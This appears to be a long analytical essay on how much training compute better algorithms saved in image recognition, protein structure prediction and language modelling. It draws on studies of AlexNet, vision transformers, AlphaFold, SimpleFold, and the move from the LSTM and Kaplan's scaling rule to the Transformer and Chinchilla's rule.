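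Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Top-5 error is the share of pictures whose correct label is not among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet was a neural network with eight layers and 60 million parameters that learned its features from the pixels. By 2015 the best top-5 error had fallen to 3.57%, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

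Training AlexNet took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, each with three gigabytes of memory. The historian Hansen Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, writes that the computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, and that he adjusted and retrained the network over about a year. At that speed, the machine could have completed around 70 full runs in a year. The experiments used very little computing power by later standards, but the project needed ImageNet and programmable GPUs, which had both become available only a few years earlier.

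AlexNet saved compute by using a simpler formula for each unit's output. In a small test network, this cut the training steps needed to reach a given error by a factor of six. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks without it. Dropout, which randomly switches off half the units in some layers during training, roughly doubled the number of steps but kept the network from memorising its examples. The team expected that faster GPUs and larger datasets alone would improve the results.

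### How convolution saves compute

AlexNet's first five layers are convolutional, so each unit processes a small part of its layer's input, and each layer applies the same filters at every position. This design builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern can appear anywhere in a picture.

The first layer's input is 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. A unit connected to all of them would need one multiplication for each. A convolutional unit is connected only to a patch of 11 × 11 pixels, so it needs 363 multiplications, about 415 times fewer.

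Sharing the filters also reduces the number of weights the network has to learn. The layer has 96 filters with 363 weights each, about 35,000 in total. A fully connected layer of the same size would have about 38 billion, based on the unit counts that Krizhevsky and colleagues give.

The factor of 415 shows that human insight about pictures made the problem far smaller before training began. It is not a measured compute-equivalent gain, because nobody trained the fully connected version to the same accuracy. Convolution was much older than AlexNet. Yann LeCun used it to recognise handwritten digits in the 1980s, but large networks for detailed pictures needed more computing power than was practical until GPUs improved.

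### A 44-fold fall in training compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later designs needed to match AlexNet. They set the target at 79.1% top-5 accuracy and trained newer networks from scratch, mostly using public code. They calculated each network's training compute by multiplying the operations per image, the number of training images, and the number of passes through the training set needed to reach the target.

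The compute required fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. The table lists the networks that set a new efficiency record. The total reduction is the product of the other two factors, apart from rounding.

| Network | Total reduction in compute | Reduction in operations per pass | Reduction in passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 4.3 | 0.38 | 11 |
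| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 1.35 | 8.2 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44 | 2.0 | 22 |

GoogLeNet used more operations per pass than AlexNet but needed far fewer passes. More of the ShuffleNets' reduction in computation came from using fewer operations per pass, partly because they left out many of the connections between units.

Hernandez and Brown estimated hardware progress using the original rate of Moore's law, which gives an 11-fold improvement over the same seven years. Hardware and algorithmic gains multiply, so together they would cut the cost of reaching AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of about 480. However, the 11-fold figure is based on a conventional rate of progress, not on measurements of the chips people actually used.

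The 44-fold result depends on some details of the test. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how fast the newer networks adjusted their parameters, which often raised the measured savings by a factor of two to four. But the rate was similar for a harder target. The compute needed to match ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, halved every 17 months.

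Newer designs did not always need less compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy. VGG-11 needed 38% more, although it eventually became more accurate than AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown think their method underestimates overall progress because it leaves out the advances that first made AlexNet's accuracy possible.

The method also counts only the final training run. EfficientNet's design came partly from an automated search over possible networks, and the 44-fold figure excludes the compute used for that search.

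### Estimating progress from published results

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used published results instead of retraining old networks. Starting from a collection of 124 vision models, they fitted an equation for accuracy on ImageNet:

accuracy ≈ s(C) × s(D)

C = a + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × log(compute)

The function s is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. C represents effective compute, and D has the same form but uses the number of training images. A year of algorithmic progress adds 0.159 to C, as much as a 2.8-fold increase in training compute would. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on resampled data, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months on average.

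The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, halving every nine months would reduce the compute required by a factor of about 670, but the factor would be 13 million at the short end of the interval and only 10 at the long end. The 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found is well inside the interval.

Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values to divide the credit among the date, the compute and the data. They changed these from an old model's values to a new one's, in every possible order, and averaged each factor's contribution to the predicted accuracy. In the table, ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L are convolutional networks and ViT-e is a vision transformer.

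| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no change |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Over the whole period, algorithms and compute contributed about equally, with algorithms contributing more in the early years and compute more later. Most of the algorithmic gains reduced the amount of compute needed rather than the number of images.

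Part of the difference from the 16-month estimate comes from the choice of accuracy target. In the fitted equation, the halving time is 7.7 months for 60% accuracy on the first guess but only 0.67 months for 88%. Old methods would need enormous compute to reach today's accuracy, if they could reach it at all, so a hard target makes algorithmic progress look much faster. Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that newer software libraries helped the old networks that Hernandez and Brown retrained. This seems less convincing, because the earlier study counted operations, which a faster library does not change.

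A more serious limitation is that the equation treats a year of progress as equally valuable at every level of compute. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that some gains may depend on scale. They cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who modernised LeCun's 1989 digit-recognition network and cut its errors by more than half without extra data or compute. But when he tried a miniature vision transformer with the same compute, it performed poorly.

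### Vision transformers

The Transformer was designed for text and has no built-in knowledge of pictures. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied it to images with as few changes as possible. They cut each picture into small squares, often 16 × 16 pixels, and fed them to the model as if they were words. The model can combine information from any two squares from the first layer on, but it has to learn how the squares fit together.

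Vision transformers trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. The gap was much smaller with 14 million images, and the transformers scored higher when trained on Google's private collection of 303 million.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained on parts of the private collection. One small transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that used similar computing power when both trained on 9 million pictures, but better with 90 million or more. The assumptions built into convolution help when data is limited because the network does not have to learn them, but a transformer can learn the patterns it needs if it has enough data.

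In a controlled comparison on the full collection, vision transformers needed two to four times less compute than the convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy. Hybrids of the two did slightly better than pure transformers at small budgets, but the difference disappeared in larger models. These results fit Sutton's argument, because built-in knowledge stopped helping as data and compute grew.

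### Better convolutional networks

The comparison used modified ResNets, a convolutional design from 2015. Researchers soon tested transformers against newer designs. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented a modernised convolutional network that matched or beat a leading type of vision transformer of similar size, including after pretraining on the larger version of ImageNet. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with the Transformer's attention mechanism, and one version reached 90.88% accuracy on ImageNet with 1.5 times less computation than a very large vision transformer that scored 90.45%.

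In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) made the comparison with much more computing power. They took NFNets, convolutional networks from 2021, and trained them with no design changes on about 4 billion labelled pictures. They compared them with published vision transformers, which had been trained on a similar collection of about 3 billion, and estimated how long each model would take to train on the same type of Google chip.

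| Model | Type | Accuracy on ImageNet | Pretraining time in chip-core hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

The two designs performed almost equally well for the same training time. The comparison favours NFNets somewhat, because their developers optimised them for this chip and they run less well on others. Still, much of the transformers' early advantage probably came from comparing them with an older convolutional design.

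Smith and colleagues think their result supports the bitter lesson, because compute and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. The result also shows that built-in knowledge does not necessarily hurt performance at large scale. Transformers may still be more convenient, for instance when developers want one design for both images and text.

### Evidence since 2025

Forecasters still use the older estimates. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeats the 44-fold figure, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses Erdil and Besiroglu's rate of about a 2.5-fold gain each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies a fixed target to newer models across many tests, but has too few starting models of different sizes to check whether the gains depend on scale.

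In newer work on language models, Gundlach and colleagues found that when gains grow with compute, the measured rate of progress depends strongly on which old method is the reference. This is a reason to treat any single rate with caution. The 44-fold figure describes progress at AlexNet's level of accuracy, and AlexNet is one of many possible references.

*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) compared CLIP and MaMMUT, two methods for training models on pictures and text together. CLIP made fewer errors in small training runs, but MaMMUT consistently overtook it somewhere between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP. A comparison using only as much compute as AlexNet's training run, about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, would probably have favoured CLIP.

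## AlphaFold 2: biological knowledge built into the model

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Reading the sequence of amino acids is cheap, but working out the shape in a laboratory takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that experimenters had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins by 2021, while billions of sequences were known. The paper describes DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shape from the sequence. Its designers built a lot of biology and geometry into it, which makes it a good test of Sutton's claim that general methods with more compute eventually overtake methods that rely on such knowledge.

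### Simulating the physics

In principle, a computer can simulate how a protein folds by calculating the forces between its atoms and moving them in tiny steps. In 1998 Duan and Kollman simulated one microsecond of the folding of a protein fragment of 36 amino acids in water. This took two months on parallel supercomputers, according to *Bridging Molecular Docking to Molecular Dynamics in Exploring Ligand-Protein Recognition Process*. D. E. Shaw Research later built Anton, a supercomputer for these simulations. It simulated one small protein for 100 microseconds as it folded from a fully extended chain, and another, already folded, for a millisecond. *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science* estimates that Anton performed at least ten times better than conventional computers.

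A simulation needs accurate formulas for the forces as well as enough computing time, because a faster machine still produces the wrong shape if the formulas are wrong. *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* treats the two as separate limits.

John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, once worked at a company that had custom chips for simulating proteins. In a talk transcribed in InfoCaptor's *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*, he recalls losing access to them when he went to graduate school. He didn't want to do the same work with less compute, so he turned to statistics and machine learning.

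### What AlphaFold 2 built in

The first AlphaFold, from 2018, used off-the-shelf machine learning, according to Vanderbilt University (2024). A neural network predicted the distances between amino acids, and a separate procedure then looked for a shape that fitted those distances. For AlphaFold 2, the team designed a new network around what biologists and physicists knew about proteins.

Much of that knowledge concerns evolution. Before AlphaFold 2 makes a prediction, standard search programs find related proteins in other organisms and line up their sequences position by position. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein often change together over evolution, because a mutation in one can favour a matching mutation in the other. AlphaFold 2 learns to interpret these correlations instead of calculating them with a fixed formula. During training, it fills in entries that the designers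 have hidden in the alignment.

The network also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. AlphaFold 2 therefore updates the entry for each pair using the other two sides of the triangles that the pair forms with a third amino acid. This takes a lot of computation. A protein with 256 amino acids has about 65,000 entries and 17 million combinations of three positions, and doubling its length multiplies the combinations by eight. After 48 blocks of processing, another part of the network places the atoms in space. The network then feeds its output back in as input several times to refine the structure.

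Finally, the AlphaFold 2 team used compute to make more training data from the model's own predictions. They trained a first version on structures determined in the laboratory and used it to predict structures for 355,993 other sequences. They kept the confident predictions and trained the network again from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from this new set. To keep the network from simply reproducing the earlier predictions, they showed it only parts of each protein and fewer related sequences.

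### Accuracy and training compute

Every two years, research groups test their methods in CASP, a competition to predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. In CASP14, held in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median error in backbone position of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. On the organisers' summed score, AlphaFold 2 got 244.0 and the second-placed group got 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

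Another common measure, GDT, scores predictions from 0 to 100 based on how many amino acids are close to their true positions. According to *Where to From Here?*, AlphaFold 2 scored above 90, a level comparable to experiments, on about 70% of the targets. Jumper puts its lead over the first AlphaFold at about 30 GDT points.

Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, or almost four core-years. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, the blogger couteiral estimates that this is equivalent to about 50,000 hours on A100 GPUs, or $80,000. The 11 days do not include training the first version, which produced the extra training data, and the team also trained five final models rather than one. Preparing alignments for training on this scale takes millions of hours on ordinary processors, according to *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction*.

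The experiments needed even more compute than the final model. In a talk transcribed by InfoCaptor, Jumper says people should not be distracted by the compute for the final model, because the real cost is "the cost of ideas that didn't work". AlphaFold 2 is therefore weak evidence that good researchers can manage without experiments.

Reproducing AlphaFold 2 was easier than developing it. *OpenProteinSet* describes how the OpenFold project retrained the network on 44 A100 GPUs. The retrained version scored 73.8 GDT on 90 targets from the next CASP, compared with 74.6 for the original. But training everything from scratch was too expensive, so the project used DeepMind's finished model to generate the predicted structures in its training data.

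### Which parts mattered

Jumper and colleagues tested the design by removing parts of it. The table combines several results from their paper with the estimate for rotation-aware attention that Jumper gave in his talk.

| Part removed | Change in GDT points |
|---|---|
| BFD, a sequence database | −0.4 |
| MGnify, another sequence database | −0.7 |
| Both databases | −6.1 |
| Attention that gives the same result however the protein is rotated | −2 to −3 |
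| Averaging over different samples of the alignment | little or none |
| Final adjustment using a physics model | none |

Both databases include sequences from environmental samples such as soil or seawater. Removing either one made little difference because the other supplied much of the same information. A researcher who tested them only one at a time could have concluded that neither was important. Most predictions barely changed even when both were removed, but a few got worse by more than 20 points. Accuracy fell sharply when an alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, and adding sequences beyond 100 helped little.

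The rotation-aware attention accounted for no more than a tenth of AlphaFold 2's gain over the first version, though many researchers had thought it explained the model's success. The network remained accurate with only one of its two kinds of triangle update, but it did best with both. Repeated refinement helped markedly and added little training time. In his Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, Jumper (2024) answers "All of it" to the question of which parts mattered.

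Jumper says that replacing the older convolutional networks with a standard transformer, a general-purpose design, left accuracy about the same, and that the large gains came from adding many medium-sized ideas. Some of these ideas looked bad at first. In October 2018 the team connected the first AlphaFold's distance predictions to an early version of the new structure-building network. The result was about 2 GDT points worse than the published system, but it convinced the team that a single network could do the whole job.

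Researchers in Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory later trained the AlphaFold 2 design on 1% of the available data, and it matched the first AlphaFold. Jumper concludes that research was worth a hundredfold increase in data. This is a saving in data, not a compute-equivalent gain.

### The cost of the data

AlphaFold 2 depended on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists started about 50 years ago. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) points out that the achievement built on decades of experimental work. Jumper estimates that a typical structure takes a year or two of effort and costs around $100,000. The archive held about 140,000 structures in 2018, when AlphaFold 2's training data ended. At that price, they would have cost $14 billion, more than 100,000 times couteiral's estimate for the training run.

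AlphaFold 2 replaced long simulations with a prediction that takes about a minute on a GPU for a protein of 384 amino acids. It could do so only because laboratories had already determined the structures of many other proteins. That laboratory work was the largest expense, and the comparison between insight and brute force leaves it out. AlphaFold 2 also does less than a simulation, which shows how a protein moves.

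### AlphaFold 3 drops some of the special structure

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that many of AlphaFold 2's rules applied only to amino acids and made other molecules harder to handle. They had also found that removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's structure-building module reduced accuracy only modestly.

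They replaced that module with a fairly standard diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and gradually removes the noise. It has no built-in treatment of rotation and does not need the penalties that kept chemical bonds realistic in AlphaFold 2. They also cut the number of blocks that process alignments from 48 to four, but kept the 48 blocks that process pairs largely unchanged. The new model still depends on alignments about as much as AlphaFold 2 did.

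AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than a late version of AlphaFold 2 on single proteins and protein complexes. It also used more compute in each training step, because each step had twice as many examples and the examples were initially 384 units long instead of 256. The work on pairs grows with the square or cube of the length, so together, these changes meant that this part of a step needed roughly 4.5 to 7 times as much computation. According to Supercomputing System AI Lab's *MegaFold*, an AlphaFold 3 training step takes about ten times as long as one for an ordinary transformer of the same size.

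The training data also changed. AlphaFold 3 was trained on structures released up to September 2021 and on predictions from the earlier models. Without those predictions, it tended to wrongly predict compact shapes for parts of proteins that have no fixed structure.

### SimpleFold uses a general transformer

Apple's SimpleFold (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, using standard transformer blocks with no alignments, pair table or triangle updates. It predicts a structure by moving atoms from random starting positions, and it learns about rotation by training on randomly rotated proteins.

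The table compares it with AlphaFold 2 on 70 CASP14 targets. The compute figures are for one pass through the network on a protein of 256 amino acids.

| Model | Parameters | Trillion operations per pass | Training structures | Mean GDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 95 million | 30.9 | under 0.5 million | 78.3 |
| SimpleFold-100M | 94 million | 0.07 | about 2 million | 51.3 |
| SimpleFold-1.6B | 1.6 billion | 0.75 | about 2 million | 63.0 |
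| SimpleFold-3B | 2.9 billion | 1.4 | about 8.7 million | 63.9 |

AlphaFold 2 needs about 22 times as much computation per pass as the largest SimpleFold model, even though it has built-in geometry and one-thirtieth as many parameters. Training compute per step works out to almost the same for both, because the SimpleFold model processed 3,072 examples in each step and AlphaFold 2 only 128.

AlphaFold 2's main training stage took about 78,000 steps. Wang and colleagues compared training sets for a medium-sized SimpleFold after 400,000 steps. If they trained the largest SimpleFold for as many steps, its training used about five times as much compute as AlphaFold 2's main stage. This estimate is rough because it leaves out AlphaFold 2's repeated refinement.

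It also leaves out ESM2, a language model trained on protein sequences, which SimpleFold uses in place of alignments. Epoch AI finds that the top protein language models used about ten times as much training compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold. SimpleFold is also not always faster to use. At its standard setting of 500 steps, the largest version takes 37 seconds on an H100 GPU for a protein of 256 amino acids, while AlphaFold 2 takes 8 seconds. The two are equally fast for a protein of 1,024 amino acids.

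SimpleFold was trained mostly on structures predicted by two earlier specialised models, AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. Only about 160,000 of its training structures were experimental. Wang and colleagues tested how much this mattered with a 700-million-parameter version. It scored 50.1 on CASP14 after training on experimental structures alone, 56.5 after two rounds of learning from its own predictions, and 59.1 with predictions from the specialised models. A general transformer can therefore learn to predict protein structures without using a specialised model's predictions, but not nearly as well as AlphaFold 2.

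SimpleFold scored higher than AlphaFold 2 on proteins that people had designed from scratch, 87.7 compared with 85.0. Such proteins have no natural evolutionary history, so knowledge of evolution should help less. On ordinary targets, more scale did not seem to be closing the gap with AlphaFold 2 quickly. Going from 1.6 to 3 billion parameters, with four times as many training structures, added less than one GDT point on CASP14.

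Some of AlphaFold 2's built-in knowledge was useful only for a time. Its special treatment of rotation was removed three years later, and accuracy still improved. The alignments and the processing of residue pairs have lasted longer, although they more clearly reduce the need for data than the need for compute. Vision transformers overtook an older convolutional design once they were trained on tens of millions of images, but laboratories add only about 12,000 protein structures a year. More compute will not make the remaining biological knowledge unnecessary unless it can also produce training data as good as the laboratories' data.

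## Language models from 2012 to 2023: the Transformer and gains that grow with scale

Text is much cheaper to collect than protein structures, so developers of language models could keep enlarging both their models and their training sets. Between 2012 and 2023 they also changed how the models worked, above all by replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer. Estimates of how much training compute the better methods saved range from about 20-fold to more than 20,000-fold. Much of this disagreement arises because the estimates consider training runs of different sizes, and the Transformer's advantage seems to grow with compute.

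### An estimate from 231 published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for more than 400 language models, mostly from published papers. For 231 of them they had the model's size, the amount of training text, the publication date and the perplexity on one of three standard test sets. They then fitted an equation of this form:

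L = A / (N · e^(g·t))^α + B / (D · e^(h·t))^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second as the training set grows. Better methods make each parameter more effective at rate g and each token more effective at rate h. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, better methods raise effective compute at the rate g + h.

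By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold gain each year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from a 6.4-fold to a 1.8-fold yearly gain. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation, and the ten that best predicted held-out models gave a similar central figure of 7.8 months.

Extending the trend across 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain in efficiency of about 22,000-fold. Training compute grew roughly a million-fold over the same period, so better methods supplied about 42% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also divided the credit for the drop in perplexity from one model to another, using the Shapley method that Erdil and Besiroglu had applied to image recognition. The LSTM is a type of recurrent neural network (RNN).

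| Comparison | Larger models and more data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| LSTM (2016) to Transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |

Better methods contributed a smaller share in the later comparisons. Ho and colleagues think this is mainly because developers began raising their compute budgets much faster, since the methods did not seem to improve any more slowly after 2018.

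The 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data, and they had little chance of doing so, because early researchers rarely trained old designs with enormous amounts of compute. They warn against concluding that a tiny model with every modern improvement could match a much larger old one. More direct comparisons gave mixed results. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, but the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, another large model from 2019, halved every 14.9 months.

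### Compute and methods improved together

Developers adopted better methods while they were also training larger models, so the data could not cleanly separate the effects of the two. The fitted values of g and h were so uncertain that neither was statistically distinguishable from zero, and only the combined rate was reasonably certain. Versions of the equation whose exponents changed over time fitted almost as well as the preferred one, so the data couldn't show whether the gains were the same at every scale.

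The equation also treats all developers at a given date as equally skilled. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) casts doubt on this, estimating that differences between developers' private methods changed the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. Improvements shared by the whole industry gave only a 7.5-fold gain over the study's period.

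*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how such differences could distort the estimate. Developers choose how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small tests. If those with the best methods also use the most data, the equation attributes some of the gains from better methods to the data and underestimates progress. It overestimates progress if developers with excellent methods use less data because they can outperform others without more.

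Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes that Ho and colleagues had collected, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The equation's estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between skill and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

Some evidence suggests that the published estimate is too high. Ho and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.04 for data, while experiments that held the method fixed gave about 0.37. With a low exponent, extra data appears to help very little, so the improvement is counted as progress over time instead. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by the exponent, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 would lower the rate about ninefold. The estimated gain in data efficiency would fall from about 2.5-fold a year to about 10% a year.

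Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues note that about 80% of their models with known training compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range in which scaling laws with low and high exponents look similar. More published results of the same kind would not settle the question. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers deliberately vary the method and the compute.

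### LSTMs and Transformers

A long short-term memory (LSTM) network reads a text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory from each token to the next. At each step, it calculates what to erase from the memory, what to add, and what to use for its next prediction. It can use a word from 100 tokens earlier only if some trace of that word remains after 100 updates.

Researchers at Google introduced the Transformer in 2017. For each position in the text, it uses a mechanism called attention to calculate how relevant each earlier token is and combine their information accordingly, so it can use a distant word as easily as a nearby one. In training, the Transformer can also process every position in a passage at the same time, which suits GPUs much better than working through the tokens in order.

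Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer was worth a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That is nearly two years of progress at the average rate they found. But in their equation, the Transformer lowers loss by the same percentage at every scale, so the equation can capture little of any advantage that grows with compute.

### Removing one improvement at a time

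Gundlach and colleagues ran the kind of experiments Whitfill recommended. They began with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That loss corresponds to a perplexity of 200, so the models were very weak.

| Change | Gain in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each main calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
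| AdamW, a method that adapts the size of each parameter's adjustments, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the 2017 version | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer formula for the units' outputs | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for rescaling | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for reducing the size of adjustments during training | under 1.05 |

These gains did not multiply as expected. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with older versions of four components: rescaling, position encoding, output formula and schedule. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern version would have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, compared with 21.7 times less if the gains had multiplied.

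Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine may perform worse there than in the original car because the other parts no longer suit it, so an experiment that replaces only the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The size of the effect depends on how it is calculated, though. The 1.33-fold and 7.9-fold gains come from smooth curves fitted to many runs. Individual training runs gave 2.7 and 5.9, which puts the four changes much closer to the expected 3.55.

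The small models can't explain a 22,000-fold gain in either case. Gundlach and colleagues included estimates from other papers for improvements they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9-fold gain gives about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

### The Transformer's steeper curve

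Gundlach and colleagues then trained each design at many sizes. Their LSTMs had between 1.6 and 20.5 million parameters and their Transformers between 1.6 and 29 million. All of them used the same source of web text and the same tokens, and the team tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, separately for each design. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. For each design they fitted a scaling law with a floor of 1.9:

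L = 1.9 + A · C^(−α)

| Design | A | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The curves for the two Transformers have almost the same slope, so the gain from improvements made after 2017 is nearly the same at every scale. The LSTM's curve is much flatter, with an exponent of 0.067 compared with 0.089 for the retro Transformer. The retro Transformer's gain over the LSTM therefore grows roughly as the fourth root of the compute an LSTM would need, or by a factor of about 1.8 for each tenfold increase in that compute.

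Researchers could already have seen the Transformer's advantage in small runs. The retro Transformer reached a loss of 5.3 with around 10¹⁵ FLOP, and at that loss it was about six times as efficient as the LSTM. A laboratory with very little compute for experiments could have picked the Transformer, although it couldn't have known how large the advantage would become.

### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

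The other large gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and the amount of training text. In their 2020 work on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models. By their rule, a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model with 5.4 times as many parameters on only 1.9 times as much text.

In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann found that this was a mistake, and that parameters and training text should grow at similar rates. Their rule is named after Chinchilla, a model they trained to test it. Under one published set of their constants, the best use of ten times the compute is to train a model with 2.8 times as many parameters on 3.5 times as much text. A common rule of thumb based on this work is 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained earlier, used about 1.7.

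Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain without training any models. They assumed that Hoffmann's formula for the loss was correct, calculated the loss from following Kaplan's rule, and then worked out how much compute Chinchilla's rule would need to match it. The table applies their formula to four compute budgets.

| Compute under Kaplan's rule, in FLOP | Gain from Chinchilla's rule |
|---|---|
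| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |
| 10²⁶ | 130 |

Ho and colleagues did a similar calculation and found a gain of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and a gain of 4 for Google's much larger PaLM.

Unlike the Transformer's advantage, this gain was hard to notice in small runs. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the correction took so long because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required an expensive series of large runs. Cleverer researchers might have suspected the error sooner, but would still have needed a lot of compute for experiments to show that it mattered.

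### Adding up the gains at 2023 scale

Gundlach and colleagues used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the training budget for 2023. At that budget, the fitted curve for the retro Transformer gives a loss of about 2.71. An LSTM on its own fitted curve would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the same loss, or about 1,400 times as much. This is close to the factor of 1,309 that Gundlach and colleagues report, given that the published exponents have only three decimal places.

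The factor of 1,309 assumes that the Transformer's developers divided their compute well between model size and training data. Before 2022 they tended to follow something like Kaplan's rule, which was 3.7 times less efficient at this scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore attribute a gain of 352 to the move from the LSTM to the Transformer and the remaining 3.7 to the change of rule. They also include a factor of 2.6 for scale-invariant improvements, which matches the 1.33-fold gain from modernising the Transformer multiplied by an assumed twofold gain from mixture of experts.

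| Improvement | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-invariant improvements | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The table uses logarithms because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. These figures come from the latest revision of the work. The first version put the total at 6,930, as does Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The large change between versions indicates how uncertain the total is, but the share from scale-dependent changes stayed close to 90%.

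The new total of 3,360 works out to a gain of about 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues report a 6.5-fold gap between this total and the estimate of 22,000 from Ho and colleagues. The gap is wider over the same period, because Ho and colleagues counted from 2014. Gundlach and colleagues attribute to them a gain of 2.83-fold a year, which would give about 93,000 over the 11 years from 2012. Better datasets and tokens might explain some of the difference, since the new total leaves them out.

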